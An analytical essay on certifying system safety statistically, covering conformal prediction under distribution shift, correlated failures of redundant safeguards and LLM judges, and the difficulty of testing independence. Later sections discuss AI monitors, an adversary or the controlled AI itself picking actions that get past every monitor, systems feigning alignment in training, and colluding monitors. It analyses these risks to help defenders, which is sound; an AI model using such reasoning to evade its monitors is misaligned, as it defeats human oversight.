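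Assuming independence does little harm in some cases. Doubts about negative correlation have almost no effect when there are no failures, because negatively correlated runs would probably have produced some. Early in testing, the curves that allow for doubt about independence nearly coincide with those that don't, and they stay close for longer if the assessor had strong evidence before testing began. The last column shows another case, a system simple enough to be free of faults, which could pass a million tests because it has none.

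A few failures can even help, because they prove that the runs are not perfectly correlated. Later successes then count as evidence again, and confidence can approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests needed.

The method is deliberately pessimistic, treating a 5 percent doubt as a 5 percent chance of perfect correlation in a system that falls just short of the requirement. A developer who resets the system between runs could reasonably argue that such strong correlation is impossible, but would need evidence other than the test results. The model may also be too simple, because it links each run only to the one before and keeps the correlation constant over time.

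### Conformal prediction and lost coverage

Even with unlimited independent runs, test results can be misleading if deployment differs from the tests. For conformal prediction, which uses past errors to build a set that contains the true value with a chosen probability, it is fairly easy to bound how much this difference lowers that probability.

Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and the developer has recorded the size of the error on 99 occasions. The developer sorts the errors and uses the 90th smallest, say 0.5 metres, as the radius of a circle around the next prediction. If the 99 occasions and the next one are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90 percent probability of being among the 90 smallest, which puts the pedestrian inside the circle. Statisticians call this probability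 the coverage. The argument works for any predictor, because a bad one produces a larger radius.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the coverage lost when the data are not exchangeable. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the whole sequence of observations and the same sequence with the new observation and the i-th old one swapped. Coverage then falls short of its target by at most

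(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1)

If the observations are independent, dᵢ is at most 2δᵢ − δᵢ², where δᵢ is the distance between the distributions of the i-th old observation and the new one. Suppose the developer collected the 99 errors in summer, the robot now works in winter, and every δᵢ is 0.03. Then each dᵢ is at most 0.0591, so the loss is at most 0.0585 and coverage is at least 84 percent. If the developer needs 80 percent coverage, the breakdown value is δ ≈ 0.052, and the bound no longer guarantees that coverage if every δᵢ is larger.

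*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that the loss is at most δ when all the old observations have the same distribution. This raises the guaranteed coverage in winter to 87 percent.

Barber and colleagues also let the analyst give less weight to older data. Suppose that 50 old observations are at a distance of 0.1 from current conditions and 50 recent ones are at 0.01. With equal weights, a 90 percent target guarantees only about 80 percent coverage. Ignoring the old observations raises the guarantee to 88 percent, but the smaller sample makes the radius less stable. The analyst must choose the weights without looking at the data. In records of Australian electricity use, the ordinary method's coverage dropped far below 90 percent for a long period, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to the target.

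The same bound holds if the distances compare only the prediction errors. This can help a lot. Snow, for example, changes almost every pixel of a camera image but may hardly affect the robot's errors. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) goes further by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which considers only events of the form "the value is at most t". In one of its examples, the total variation bound allows a loss of coverage approaching 2, which is meaningless because a probability can't fall by more than 1, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still supports 90 percent coverage in large samples.

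The size of the shift between testing and deployment is hard to measure. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the probability densities, and offers alternatives that use unlabelled data from deployment.

### Shift caused by the policy itself

A shift need not come from the weather. Acting on a certificate can change the conditions under which the developer obtained it.

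One reason deployment differs from testing is that a new policy visits different situations. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A shield is a filter that blocks unsafe actions, and ordinary shields require the aircraft's true position. Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction to turn each image into a set of possible positions that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. Their shield permits an action only if it is safe enough for every position in the set.

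The guarantee covers one decision at a time. With probability at least 1 − α, a permitted action can be followed by actions that keep the risk of leaving the taxiway at or below a limit λ over a fixed number of steps, provided that perception is perfect from then on. Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole journey to future work. For shields with perfect perception, they do prove that the risk after n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. But at λ = 0.1, the strictest setting in their experiments, this bound is 96 percent after 30 steps.

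The calibration images came from a simulated robot placed at random on the taxiway. Suppose the predicted sets miss the true position in 2 percent of images near the centre and 30 percent near the edge. If a tenth of the calibration images come from near the edge, the average miss rate is 4.8 percent, so the sets pass a test that requires them to contain the true position 95 percent of the time. A policy that spends 40 percent of its time near the edge would have a miss rate of 13.2 percent with the same camera and predictor. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration data should come from the shielded system. They suggest running that system in simulation, recalibrating on the new data and repeating, but they don't prove that this restores the guarantee.

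In the simulations, raising the required coverage from 95 to 99.5 percent made the aircraft leave the taxiway less often, but it also produced larger sets of possible positions, so the aircraft more often had no permitted action. The paper does not cover what the aircraft should do then, so the reduction in failures improves safety only if stopping is safe.

People can also react to a new policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that keeps a conformal safety radius around a pedestrian's predicted path. If the car changes its route because of the radius, the pedestrian may walk differently, and the prediction errors may then differ from those the developer used to calculate the radius.

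Their method adds a margin before each policy update. The developer runs the current policy many times and computes the ordinary conformal radius q. The margin is the largest change in the car's controls multiplied by a constant that limits how strongly pedestrians respond. Since the new policy depends on the new radius, which in turn depends on the new policy, the method solves for both together. Let κ, which must be below 1, be the most that the margin can grow for each unit of change in the radius. If the old radius r is larger than q, the new one is

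(q + κr)/(1 + κ)

In a simulation with small drones, the radius r was 8 metres, q was about 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. After five updates, the radius was about 1 metre.

In the simulation with a car, pedestrians moved away from it, but the predictor was deliberately designed not to account for this. The predicted region was supposed to contain the pedestrian's path 90 percent of the time. When the developer calculated the radius once, without any interaction, and never updated it, coverage was close to zero. With recalibration but no extra margin, coverage also fell to near zero in the early rounds, then recovered once the radius settled. The full method kept its coverage throughout and settled at a radius of about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the outdated certificate. A pedestrian outside the region isn't necessarily in danger, especially if they are moving away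 from the car, but the proof of safety no longer applies.

In the drone simulation, none of the methods had any collisions. The other drones had learned to fly among cautious neighbours, so they hardly changed their behaviour when the policy changed. Whether an outdated certificate fails therefore depends on how strongly others react, and the method requires a limit on that reaction. For a car among pedestrians, this means that small changes in how the car drives can cause only small changes in how people walk. A hesitating pedestrian who steps out or stays put depending on a slight change in the car's speed would violate this limit.

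Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, instead recalibrate repeatedly until the radius and the other agents' behaviour stop changing. They prove that this happens if each change in behaviour leads to a smaller one in the next round. In simulations, success rates were up to 9.6 percent higher than with other conformal methods. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this proof establishes convergence but not coverage after each update. It also notes that some other methods guarantee only long-run average coverage. A system could average 90 percent over a year with full coverage on 329 days and none on 36 foggy days.

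### Choosing a policy with the calibration data

Even if nobody reacts, a certificate can fail when the developer uses the same data to choose the policy and to certify it. Suppose 20 candidate policies each cause harm in 10 percent of runs, and the developer tests each one in 100 separate runs. The lowest measured harm rate will typically be about 5 percent. If the developer deploys that policy and uses its test result as the risk estimate, the estimate will be about half the true risk.

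*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. The method starts with a policy known to be safe enough and a more ambitious, untested one. For each action, it takes the smaller of the ambitious policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results so that they add to 1. If there are two routes, and the safe policy takes the faster one 10 percent of the time and the ambitious policy takes it 60 percent of the time, β = 2 gives a policy that takes it one third of the time.

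The method reweights the safe policy's data to estimate the risk at each β. It starts from the most cautious value and increases β until the estimate, with an allowance for the worst possible next outcome, would exceed the tolerance α. If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × s

where s measures how much the chosen β changes, on average and in relative terms, when one calibration observation is replaced. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and s = 0.02, the guaranteed limit is 11.8 percent instead of 10.

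In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the method, more than 80 percent of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept this share near the chosen limit, and when the limit was fairly loose, the search also found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. However, the theorem requires exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

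The guarantee is possible because the developer knows exactly how the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old policy's. It does not cover changes in the situations the policy encounters. When those situations change, Prinster and colleagues say, users may have to recalibrate or accept some loss of control, and they cite Barber and colleagues' bound on that loss.

### Limiting harm to individuals

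Conformal methods can also replace the copula in claims about individual harm. For yes-or-no outcomes, a treatment harms someone who would do well without it but badly with it. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) limits the probability of treating such a person without assuming anything about how the two outcomes are related. If 90 percent of people do well with the treatment, it can harm at most 10 percent, because everyone it harms is among those who do badly with it.

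The simplest version of their method uses the treated half of a randomised experiment. A model predicts how likely each person is to do well if treated. For a new person, the analyst counts the treated people who did badly despite having a prediction at least as good as the new person's, adds 1, and divides by the number of treated people plus 1. The policy treats the new person only if the result is at most α. With 199 treated people and α = 5 percent, the count can be at most 9. The ranking argument behind conformal prediction then limits the probability of harm to α, even if the model's predictions are poor. The full method calibrates on either treated or untreated people, whichever group gives the tighter limit on harm.

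This limit applies to the whole population, not just to the people treated. With α = 5 percent, a policy that treats one person in ten could harm half of those it treats.

The guarantee also assumes that new people come from the same population as the experiment and that treating one person doesn't affect another. For data without randomisation, Jin and Egami assume that there is no hidden common cause of treatment and response. The harm rate then approaches the target in large samples if the analyst correctly models either who gets treated or how people respond. Allowing for a hidden common cause would require a sensitivity parameter such as Λ.

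If new people come from a different population, a shift of δ in total variation distance can raise the harm rate by at most δ. With α = 5 percent and a tolerated harm rate of 8 percent, the breakdown value is a shift of 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03. The distance has to include both of a person's possible outcomes, which nobody can observe together.

Jin and Egami say their method can be extended to populations with a different mix of recorded characteristics, as long as people with the same characteristics respond as before. They apply it to a treatment in which an AI system tries to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. If many people came to know and distrust such a system, their responses could change even though their recorded characteristics had not, and the extension would not cover this change.

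## What happens when redundant safeguards fail together?

A developer who cannot show that one safeguard fails rarely enough will often add a second. Suppose two monitors check every action that an AI system proposes, and either can block it. A harmful action gets through only if both monitors miss it. If they miss harmful actions at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

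P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the probability that both safeguards fail if their failures are independent. The second comes from the definition of correlation, which for two yes-or-no events is the difference between the true joint probability and p₁p₂, divided by the product of their standard deviations. The sum of the two terms can never exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂.

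For two monitors that each miss 1 percent of harmful actions, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Both miss | Second monitor's miss rate when the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 100% |

If the developer can accept joint misses of at most 0.1 percent, the breakdown value is a correlation of 0.09, where joint misses are ten times as frequent as under independence. The last column is probably the easiest to judge, because it shows that the second monitor has to catch 90 percent of what the first one misses.

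Lowering each monitor's miss rate doesn't remove the problem. When two monitors have the same small miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is close to ρp + p², so adding the second monitor reduces misses by a factor of at most 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, that is at most tenfold, whether each monitor misses one action in a hundred or one in a million. Halving both miss rates then roughly halves the joint rate, rather than cutting it to a quarter as it would if the misses were independent.

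Correlations are also hard to interpret when the monitors differ in quality. If one misses 1 percent and the other 0.1 percent, the highest possible correlation between their misses is only 0.31. At that value, the weaker monitor misses everything the better one misses and so adds no protection, although a reader might take 0.31 for a moderate overlap.

### When any single failure is harmful

As the machine with the shared power supply showed, correlation lowers the risk when any single failure is harmful, as in a chain where every stage has to work. If each of two stages fails 1 percent of the time, the risk is between 1 and 2 percent however the failures are related, so an analyst can add the rates and overestimate the risk by at most one percentage point.

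*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) shows how to certify such a chain more tightly by measuring how often its stages fail together. In the paper's experiments, a language model first sorts network traffic into categories, such as normal traffic or a type of attack, and then identifies the variant of the attack. Each stage produces a conformal prediction set and fails if the set omits the correct label. If the stages fail at rates p₁ and p₂, and both fail at rate q, the chain's risk is exactly p₁ + p₂ − q. To bound this risk, an auditor runs the finished chain on fresh labelled cases, adds upper confidence limits for p₁ and p₂, and subtracts a lower confidence limit for q.

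If the audit contains no joint failures, the lower limit for the joint failure rate, q, is zero, so the auditor can't subtract anything. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one joint failure, the auditor needs about 3/q cases, or 3,000 if q is 0.1 percent.

Li tested six language models on two datasets and allowed each stage to fail 5 percent of the time, so adding the rates gave a limit of 10 percent. Audits of about 400 cases for one dataset and 100 for the other gave an average upper bound of 12.4 percent, worse than the sum. With 3,500 and 1,376 cases, the bound fell to 8.6 percent when the auditor counted failures of the whole chain, and to 9.9 percent when combining separate limits for p₁, p₂ and q. The gain is small, but the audited limit also applies to the particular chain in use, while the 10 percent limit holds only on average over possible calibration samples.

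Li proves that, with three or more stages, an auditor may subtract only pairwise overlaps that link the stages without forming a loop. For three stages, this means two of the three overlaps. If all three stages always fail together at rate p, subtracting two overlaps gives the true risk, 3p − 2p = p, but subtracting all three gives a false bound of 3p − 3p = 0. The experiments cover only two-stage chains.

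The measured correlation between two stages can depend on how their tasks are defined. In an earlier version of the experiment, the second stage's labels were the first stage's labels renamed, so the two stages failed together almost by definition and their average correlation was 0.78. With a real second task, it was 0.30.

### Redundant sensors in self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have relied heavily on redundancy because rare accidents take so long to measure. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which presents Mobileye's safety model, sets a target of at most one accident from a sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, which the paper compares to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

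They propose three sensing subsystems that use different technologies. The car treats a situation as safe if at least two of the three do. Their assumption about dependence is that, for some number c, any two subsystems satisfy

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

One-sided c-approximate independence limits how much more often errors coincide than they would if they were independent, but not how much less often. With c = 1, errors coincide no more often than independent errors would. A larger c allows some positive dependence.

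Suppose each of three subsystems misses a danger with probability at most p per hour, and any two miss it together with probability at most cp². A majority misses the danger only if at least one of the three pairs does, so the probability is at most 3cp². The same bound applies to "ghosts", nonexistent dangers that the sensors report, which can make a car brake hard in front of another. The probability of either error is therefore at most 6cp². Because p is squared, a target of 10⁻⁹ requires error rates of only about 10⁻⁵ for each subsystem, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 100,000 hours of data are enough.

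This saving leaves almost no room for dependence. At p = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 6c × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target only if c is at most 1.7. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.000007. If the subsystems had error rates of 10⁻⁶, c could be as high as 167, but the correlation would still have to be below 0.0002. Assuming that c stays constant as the sensors improve is therefore a strong assumption, because the correlation has to shrink along with the error rates.

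Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that different sensors fail differently. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but a camera would tend to miss an object while lidar would report one that isn't there. These are good reasons to expect the sensors to fail together less often than two cameras would, but they cover only known causes of failure. A fault in a shared computer, for example, could affect all three subsystems. The paper also gives no measurement of c.

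*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), a later paper from Intel, assumes that a camera subsystem and a radar-and-lidar subsystem fail independently. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, they would then fail together once in 100 million hours, a tenth of the rate the paper's goal allows. A correlation of 0.0009 between their failures would use up that margin, and at 0.01 they would fail together about once in a million hours.

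Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation between the errors of two small neural networks that recognised handwritten letters or objects in tiny photographs. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58.

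Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated how much redundancy could reduce the amount of test data needed. In their most favourable scenario, testing two independent subsystems would take about 29,000 times less data than testing the whole system directly. A correlation of 0.01 between the subsystems' errors would limit the reduction to about a hundredfold, and proving a correlation low enough for the full reduction would take about as much data as the direct test. Penalising shared errors during training reduced the average correlation to zero but made the networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, but still not enough.

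The overlap was largest where the networks were most confident. The correlation was close to 1 on the least uncertain letters, compared with about 0.25 to 0.45 on the most uncertain ones. Mislabelled images may explain part of this. If the pattern holds for real safeguards, sending uncertain cases to a human would remove many errors, but most of the remaining errors would be ones the safeguards share.

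These networks were tiny by current standards and misclassified about a tenth of the letters and about a third of the photographs, so they are weak evidence about a modern car. Most newer measurements come from language models.

### Inputs that are hard for every safeguard

Safeguards can fail together even when separate teams build them. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on about 130 inputs. Instead, two or more failed on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions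 failed at once.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation a year earlier. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Even if two programmers work entirely separately, both of their versions are more likely to fail where θ is high. The probability that both fail on the same input is the average of θ², which equals

p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty across inputs. The joint rate is therefore higher than p² unless every input is equally hard.

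Suppose that 10 percent of harmful actions are hard to recognise, and that each of the two monitors misses a tenth of these and nothing else. Each monitor then misses 1 percent of harmful actions overall. If their misses are independent among the hard actions, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent, exactly the developer's limit. If instead only 2 percent of actions are hard and each monitor independently misses half of them, each still misses 1 percent overall, but both miss 0.5 percent. Difficulty makes the monitors' misses more likely to occur together, as the cold did for ice and fog.

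An input that is hard for one kind of safeguard may not be hard for another. In that case, the variance becomes a covariance between the two difficulties, as in a formula Li derives for stages that use different models. If the inputs that are hard for one safeguard are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than if the safeguards failed independently. This is a good reason to combine safeguards that work in different ways, as the camera and radar do.

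Using a different model for each stage does not necessarily make their failures independent. On one of Li's two datasets, the correlation between the stages' failures was 0.513 when the same language model ran both stages and 0.509 when different models did. When Li shuffled the cases so that the two stages' results no longer belonged to the same input, the correlation fell to 0.006. The shared failures therefore seem to come from the difficulty of the cases rather than from anything specific to one model. On the other dataset, the stages' failures were almost uncorrelated.

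### Correlated errors in language models

Developers often use one language model to check another, or let several models vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how similar different models' mistakes are, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

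These percentages can't be used in the joint-failure formula because they cover only cases where both models are wrong. They matter for voting, since wrong models that disagree may not outvote a correct one. They also matter when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake.

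Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this effect with nine judges and 39 other models. Each judge decided whether free-text answers to difficult questions were correct, without seeing the solutions. The same models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which measured their true accuracy and how similar their mistakes were. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. For example, one judge rated a small model from its own family 71 percent correct and a more accurate model from another developer 67 percent.

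In a separate study, Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. They warn that AI oversight may become less independent just as people come to rely on it more. Both studies used models that are now outdated, and neither measured how often all the models in a set fail together.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often redundant judges fail together. Nine judges from seven model families decided how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. Each judge was wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the pairs, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Nine independent judges with these error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one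 pair, but these nine were all wrong on 51. People disagree on many of the pairs, so some of these errors may reflect unclear questions.

By the design effect formula from the test-run example, the nine judges' votes are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges cannot raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6, if the average correlation stays the same. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge and about 94 percent for a simulated panel of independent judges.

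The effective number of votes measures how reliable an average is, not how often all the judges are wrong together. Two independent judges, each with an error rate of 32 percent, would both be wrong on about 10 percent of the pairs, which is twice as often as all nine real judges were wrong together. A developer who needs to know how often all the safeguards fail together has to count those cases directly.

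With three or more safeguards, even complete knowledge of how each pair fails doesn't determine how often they all fail together. Checking the 20 switches in pairs, for example, would not have revealed their dependence. In an example from Li, three components each fail half of the time and any two fail together 27 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.08. These figures are consistent with all three failing together 4 percent of the time or 27 percent of the time.

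Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that language models all failed together more than twice as often as the pairwise correlations between their errors predicted. The study gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to some of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a Gaussian copula fitted to the errors of every pair of models predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent, and a mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure of every model. Chen attributes the excess to problems on which all the models fail for a common reason, a pattern that pairwise correlations cannot capture.

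The format of a test can hide such failures. If a question has four options, at least one of 67 models will almost certainly guess the right answer. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without options, every model was wrong on the same 12.7 percent. Monitors that must answer only "safe" or "unsafe" can also be right by luck, so a test may credit them with catching problems they did not recognise.

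How much protection remains also depends on how the developer combines the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

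Fifteen monitors would miss far fewer harmful actions if any one of them could block an action than if blocking required a majority. But a single false alarm would then be enough to block a harmless action. If each monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions, together they could block up to 15 percent. Overlap among the false alarms would lower that total, so ideally the monitors would raise false alarms on the same harmless actions but miss different harmful ones.

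All of these experiments used questions with known answers, and none measured how often several monitors miss the same harmful action by an AI agent. They give a strong reason to doubt that language models err independently, but the correlations they found are not estimates for any particular set of safeguards.

### Shared weaknesses of alignment techniques

Methods for making an AI system safe can also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If they are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, and the nine additional techniques add no protection.

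A much weaker dependence would also remove most of the benefit. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a condition that makes all ten techniques fail, and that they otherwise fail independently. If each technique still has a 10 percent chance of failing overall, the correlation between any two failures is only about 0.18. But the probability that all ten fail is at least 2 percent, which is 200 million times what it would be if they were fully independent. Adding more techniques that fail under the same condition would not bring it below 2 percent.

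To look for such conditions, Dung and Mai compare seven techniques across seven possible causes of failure. The causes include sudden jumps in AI capability, systems that pretend to be aligned during training, systems that collude with one another, and tasks on which checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Dung and Mai decide by argument whether each cause could undermine each technique, and they don't estimate probabilities or correlations.

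Three of the techniques are relatively easy to add to current training methods. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI system instead, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai conclude that these three share almost all possible causes of failure, so combining them may add little protection.

Dung and Mai find a better match between debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which detects and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. A system that only pretends to be aligned could defeat representation engineering, but debate might expose it. Unlike debate, representation engineering does not rely on AI systems not to collude. Both could still fail if a model generalises dangerously from its training, a weakness Dung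 and Mai find in all but one of the seven techniques.

The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses on the list are also among the most expensive. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. The other is iterated amplification, in which a human divides difficult tasks among weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one. Developers may not accept the cost or the loss of performance.

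Two techniques that share a cause of failure could fail together, but knowing this doesn't tell us how likely it is. A cause shared by all seven techniques might be much rarer than one shared by only two. The analysis is therefore more useful for deciding which combinations to test than for calculating their risk.

Dung and Mai also recommend that researchers often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. The joint-failure formula supports this. Suppose a developer has a monitor that misses 1 percent of harmful actions. Adding a second monitor that also misses 1 percent, with a correlation of 0.3, would bring joint misses to 0.31 percent. Adding one that misses 5 percent, with a correlation of 0.02, would bring them to 0.09 percent. The second option leaves about a third as many joint misses, but a developer who compared only individual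 test scores would choose the first.

### An adversary who creates the correlation

Even a correctly measured joint-failure rate may not apply when someone is trying to cause a failure, because the rate is an average over the test inputs. Suppose two monitors miss independently in tests, so that only 0.01 percent of harmful actions get past both. A person or AI system that can work out which actions those are could choose them deliberately and succeed much more often than one time in 10,000, even though the monitors have not changed.

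An adversary can invalidate the individual miss rates as well as the independence assumption, because the developer measured those rates on ordinary inputs. The developer then cannot use the smaller of the two rates as an upper bound on how often both monitors miss. Under attack, only bounds that hold for every possible input remain valid, and empirical tests of monitors do not provide them.

One reply is that the developer can measure how often the safeguards fail together under attack. Testers who know about all the safeguards try to get past the whole set at once, and the developer uses their success rate in place of the joint failure rate on ordinary inputs. Attacking each safeguard separately would show how often each one fails, but not how often the same attack defeats them all.

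Using different safeguards still makes an adversary's task harder. An adversary who doesn't know which actions get past both monitors has to experiment, and each failed attempt can raise an alarm. If the first alarm ends the adversary's access, repeated attempts offer no advantage. An adversary guessing at random would succeed 0.01 percent of the time if the monitors were independent, or 0.11 percent at a correlation of 0.1. This protection works only if the developer acts on alarms and the adversary can't practise elsewhere.

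The reply is less convincing when the adversary is the AI system the safeguards are meant to control. Dung and Mai discuss systems that behave well during training and change their behaviour once people can no longer correct them. Tests of such a system might reveal no joint failures. Dung and Mai also consider collusion, in which AI systems that are meant to monitor one another cooperate instead. Two monitors could then make independent errors in every test and still approve the same harmful action.

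A developer can reduce the risk of collusion by including safeguards that do not rely on another AI system's cooperation. In Dung and Mai's analysis, representation engineering and training on human ratings do not carry this risk. Attack tests can use strong AI systems as well as human testers. But the testers' success rate shows only what an adversary of their ability can achieve, and a more capable one may find failures they missed.

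## Can a false assumption be detected before deployment or during it?

A developer who plans to rely on independent safeguards may want to test first whether they are independent. When failures are rare, that test takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

### The cost of proving independence

Suppose each of two monitors is allowed to miss at most one harmful action in a thousand, and the developer needs them to miss the same action at most once in a million. About 3,000 harmful test actions without a miss support each individual rate with 95 percent confidence. If the misses are independent, multiplying the two rates gives the joint rate. Without assuming independence, the developer has to test for joint misses, and the same rule (3 divided by the bound) requires 3 million actions without one. In general, confirming that joint failures occur at a rate of at most p takes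 on the order of 1/p trials, as many as testing the pair directly.

The pair has to be much better than the requirement to pass such a test reliably. A pair with a true rate of exactly one joint miss per million actions would complete 3 million actions without a joint miss only 5 percent of the time. The true rate would have to be about one in 4.3 million for the pair to have an even chance of passing.

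Testing the second monitor only on actions that the first has missed avoids running it on the others, but doesn't reduce the number of actions the developer must collect. Although 3,000 misses would be enough, collecting them still takes 3 million actions if the first monitor misses one action in a thousand.

Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same scaling through the correlation coefficient. Two subsystems that each fail at a small rate p_sub fail together at a rate of about ρp_sub + p_sub², so redundancy brings its full benefit only if ρ is at most about p_sub. If p_tol is the tolerated joint rate, p_sub is √p_tol. When the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N trials has a standard error of about 1/√N. Showing that ρ is below √p_tol therefore requires z/√N ≤ √p_tol, or

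N ≈ z²/p_tol

where z depends on the confidence level. For a tolerated rate of one in a million and a two-sided 95 percent interval, z is 1.96 and N is about 3.8 million. (The paper prints 2.7 for z², the one-sided value, which is enough for a developer who worries only about positive correlation.) The two arguments agree because, with failures this rare, the estimated correlation depends almost entirely on the number of joint failures. In 3.8 million trials with independent monitors, the developer would expect about four.

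In Gottschalk and colleagues' most favourable scenario for self-driving cars, assuming that the subsystems are independent would cut the cost of labelling test images 29,000-fold, from about 1.2 trillion euros to about 40 million. This saving requires evidence of independence from a source other than the test results, such as the design of the subsystems. Testing for a weaker claim also takes fewer actions. Showing that the two monitors miss together at most once in 100,000 actions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.009, takes 300,000 actions.

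### Testing conditional independence

Many certificates assume only that variables are independent given some others, as ice and fog might be at any given temperature. This can be impossible to test, however much data the analyst has.

To test whether ice and fog are independent, the analyst can shuffle the fog records among the nights. If they are independent, the shuffled data are as likely as the original, so a pattern that shuffling nearly always destroys is evidence of dependence. This test controls the false alarm rate for every distribution of the data. To test whether ice and fog are independent given temperature, the analyst would have to shuffle only among nights with the same temperature, which is impossible if temperature is continuous because no two nights have exactly the same one.

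Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no other method avoids this problem. If a test wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5 percent of the time for every conditionally independent distribution, then it also rejects at most 5 percent of the time when the variables are conditionally dependent, however strong the dependence. An analyst could do as well by rejecting at random 5 percent of the time. Only the conditioning variable has to be continuous, so the theorem also covers yes-or-no events such as ice and fog.

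The proof hides one variable in the far decimal places of another. Suppose we keep the first four decimals of each night's temperature and make the fifth a 1 if there was ice and a 0 if there was not. No temperature changes by more than about 0.0001 degrees, so a test will normally give the same result as before. But we can now read from the altered temperature whether there was ice, so the ice record adds no information about fog, and conditional independence holds. A test that often rejected conditional independence on the original data would also often reject it on the altered data, where rejection is a mistake. A test could be designed to detect this particular change, but Shah and Peters consider many places to hide the variable and show that at least one works.

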